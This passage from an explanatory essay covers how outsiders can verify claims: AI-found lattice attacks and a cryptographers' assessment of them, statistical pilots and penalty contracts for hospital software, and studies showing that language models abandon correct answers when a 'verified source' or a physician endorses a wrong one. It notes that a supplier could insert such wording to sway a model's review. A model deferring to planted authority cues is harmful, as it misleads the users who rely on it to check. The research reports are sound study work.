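The discovery also limits how much the NSA could have cheated. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and Valsorda allows for a choice of 16 curves from each, which makes about a billion curves (2³⁰). A method that two cryptographers had suggested for planting a weak curve would have used 2⁷⁰ possible seeds, about a trillion times as many, so that method is ruled out. The NSA could still have found a curve with a weakness that affects one in a million, but researchers would have had to miss that weakness for more than 25 years. The program also produces about twice as many valid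 seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing ones.

### What a theorem means for encryption in use

A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, so NIST has published newer standards meant to resist one. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI system had broken widely used encryption. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes two weeks of these rumours, including false claims about RSA, an older system. Anthropic then released four papers on results found by a Claude model. One described a quantum attack on lattice problems of the kind used in the standards, and the other three supported the security of lattice systems.

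Lean had checked the proofs, so there was little doubt that the theorems were true. But most people wanted to know whether their data was safe, which the theorems didn't settle. Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a mathematical breakthrough is not necessarily a cryptographic break.

In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers explained that the new attack slows the growth in the number of steps needed as a number, n, gets larger, but both standards fix n at 256. Suppose one attack takes 2ⁿ steps and another takes 10⁴⁰⁰ × n³. The second attack's step count grows far more slowly, so it is eventually much faster. At n = 256, though, the first takes about 10⁷⁷ steps and the second about 10⁴⁰⁷, and the second doesn't catch up until n is around 1,360.

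The panel found that the real attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest versions of the standards. It advised organisations to keep switching to post-quantum systems, since a much smaller quantum computer could break the old ones. It also recommended choosing the highest security level that each application can support, and combining systems that rely on different kinds of mathematics.

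A company that follows this advice defers to the panel, much as a patient defers to a doctor. It can't check the cost estimate, which the panel made with help from AI models. But the panel published specific claims that other cryptographers can dispute, and the margin is so large that the estimate could be very wrong without changing the conclusion. The panel also expects somebody to improve the attack soon, so outsiders shouldn't have to wait long for some evidence of how good its judgment was.

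Cryptographers have no proof that these standards are secure. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote in a joint statement on 5 December that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them, which is a kind of track record. That record is only good if capable people made the attempts and outsiders can find out what happened. The panel therefore urged AI companies to say which systems had resisted their attacks and how much effort they had put into attacking each one.

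The same statement announced that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported these to the US government and haven't published the attacks. Withholding the details seems sensible, because they could help criminals, but it means outsiders can't check the assurance that there is no immediate threat. Outsiders can see, however, that both companies have brought forward the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive enough to suggest that they take the problem seriously.

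### Testing an ordinary tool

A hospital choosing software to interpret blood tests has to count the software's mistakes, because neither a proof nor a single run can show that it works. External validation, a test on new data by people other than the maker, is a good start. But accuracy can vary between hospitals, as Epic's sepsis model showed, so a careful buyer would also run a pilot on its own patients. For a few months, the software would interpret their results without anyone acting on its answers, and the hospital would record what each patient turned out to have.

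The pilot has to be larger than most people would guess. Suppose a hospital would accept a system that is wrong 5% of the time but not one that is wrong 10% of the time. It decides in advance how many mistakes to allow in the pilot.

| Patients in the pilot | Buy if mistakes are at most | Chance of rejecting the 5% system | Chance of buying the 10% system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 26% | 39% |
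| 100 | 7 | 13% | 21% |
| 300 | 21 | 5% | 5% |

With 20 patients, the pilot is only somewhat better than tossing a coin. Making both kinds of error unlikely takes about 300. Comparing two rival systems takes more patients. If one is wrong 5% of the time and the other 10%, a hospital that tries them on separate groups needs about 430 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

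Running the software on 300 blood tests costs very little, but finding out the right answer for each patient is expensive because it can take further tests and a specialist's time. Checking costs even more for rare conditions. If one in ten patients with high ferritin has the inherited disorder, and the hospital wants to know how often the system misses it, it needs about 3,000 patients to get 300 who have it. At $100 to confirm each patient's diagnosis, the check would cost $300,000, which could easily be more than the price of the software. If the supplier replaces the underlying model next year, the hospital may have to repeat much of the check.

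A small clinic can't do this alone, but ten hospitals with similar patients could contribute 300 each and share the results. Continuing to record outcomes once staff start using the system would also give them the kind of feedback that helped people in Jones's experiments stop following a bad assistant.

A hospital could instead ask the supplier to bet on its own product, as in Hanson's incentive contracts. Suppose the hospital pays $10 for each blood test the system interprets, and the supplier pays back $150 for each mistake. A supplier with a 5% error rate keeps $2.50 per test on average, while one with a 10% error rate loses $5. If suppliers know how accurate their systems are, only the better one will sign. The contract then works like education in Spence's model, because it costs a good supplier less than a bad one.

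The hospital can check one in 20 results at random and charge the supplier $3,000 for each mistake it finds. The supplier's average payment is then the same as if the hospital checked every result and charged $150 per mistake. Over 10,000 blood tests, the hospital would need to check 500.

Contracts like this require the two sides to agree on what counts as a mistake, and a supplier that has never tested its system on similar patients may not know its error rate on them. A small company might refuse such a contract because a run of bad luck could bankrupt it, while a rich one with a worse product might accept the losses to win customers. Still, if a supplier advertises 95% accuracy but won't accept any penalty based on that figure, the hospital has a reason to doubt the figure.

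### Asking a language model to check

Checking takes a lot of skilled labour, which a language model might reduce. A model can read a supplier's test report in seconds and can often criticise it competently. The woman with high ferritin could ask one to compare her doctor's answer with the assistant's. This helps only if the model evaluates the answers themselves, because a model that goes by who gave them is another non-discriminating reflector.

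Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 openly available models on multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. After each question they added one line in which someone endorsed an answer, such as B. For the medical questions, this person was a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The person gave no reasons and was sometimes wrong.

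Models generally followed higher-ranked people more. A small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 54% of the MedQA medical questions right without anyone's endorsement in the prompt. When a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, its accuracy fell by 36 points, to 19%, and the model also became more confident. When the physician endorsed the right answer, its accuracy rose to 92%.

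A model that is right about half the time can reasonably follow a physician, since real physicians probably do better. But following the physician makes the model a poor check on the physician's answers. The model agreed with right answers 92% of the time and could have agreed with wrong ones as much as 81% of the time. At that higher rate of wrong agreement, the model's agreement would multiply the odds that the physician was right by only about 1.1.

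The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers took each answer directly from the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, without having it write anything, so the reasoning models apparently had no chance to reason. Oddly, one model got more algebra questions right when a professor endorsed a wrong answer than when nobody endorsed anything. Several models were close to guessing on these questions, so the endorsements had little knowledge to override.

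Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, avoided both problems. They had eight models answer trivia questions in their own words, and counted only the questions that a model got right at first. Then they added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In seven of the eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, this note turned between 45% and 88% of the correct answers into wrong ones. Notes that sounded more authoritative generally changed more answers, while a note that didn't endorse an answer changed almost none.

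A user who claimed to be an expert influenced most of the eight models less than the verified source did. Kumar and Chopra point out that companies now train models not to agree with users too readily, but that this may not stop them from deferring to a document or a search result. Only Gemini-3.1-Pro followed neither more often than the other, so the problem isn't inevitable.

A model can't look up a trivia answer during such a test, and a source that really was verified would usually be right. But when a buyer uses a model to review a brochure, the supplier has written the text. If the model gives this much weight to the word "verified", the supplier can influence the review by using that word.

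Models can also be biased by whether advice comes from a person or a machine. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms for 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane and recommending music. All eight rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100.

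The researchers then showed the models ten predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with what had happened, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the expert and the algorithm were each the better predictor half the time. The models should therefore have chosen the algorithm half the time, but they chose it about 70% of the time when the task was predicting students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend. Five of the eight models were significantly better in every task at picking the stronger predictor when it was the algorithm than when it was the expert. The models were therefore partly judging by the label, even with a track record to check. They date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

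### Making a model less impressed by status

Kumar and Chopra reduced the bias by changing the models' internal calculations. While a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared these numbers with and without an endorsement from a source, and the average difference gave them a direction, v, that roughly stands for "a source has endorsed this". They then removed that component from the model's internal state, h:

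new h = h − (h · v) v.

In three models, this reduced agreement with the wrong source by roughly 65 to 80 percentage points. In one of them, Qwen3.5, agreement fell by 70 points when the endorsement came from a source, but by only 17 when it came from a user. Removing a separate "user" direction reduced agreement more for user endorsements than for source endorsements, so a company would have to test separately for deference to sources and deference to users.

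A related method reduced agreement with wrong sources in four of the five families of open models, but failed in Gemma-4. The researchers found no loss of general ability, but they used only 300 questions from one test and 200 from another, which could easily miss a drop of a few percentage points. A buyer would also want to know whether a model altered this way still learns from sources that are right.

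Mammen and colleagues tried something similar, using the difference between answers written in the style of a professor and a high-school student. They report that removing that difference improved models' performance when an expert endorsed a wrong answer. This approach may not work everywhere, since Kumar and Chopra cite a study of medical questions in which a direction averaged over many questions had little effect. All these methods need access to the model's internals, which a hospital using a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

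Hiding the source is simpler, and anyone can do it. A buyer can delete company names, titles and words like "verified" from a document before giving it to the model, as some journals hide authors' names from reviewers. The patient could paste in both explanations without saying which is her doctor's, or ask the model for its own answer before showing it either one. The doctor's training is still evidence, but the patient can take it into account herself afterwards.

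None of this shows that the model is right about ferritin. A hospital that wants to use a model as a checker would have to test it like any other tool, by putting known mistakes into some documents and counting how many it finds. Some of those mistakes should appear under a famous name.
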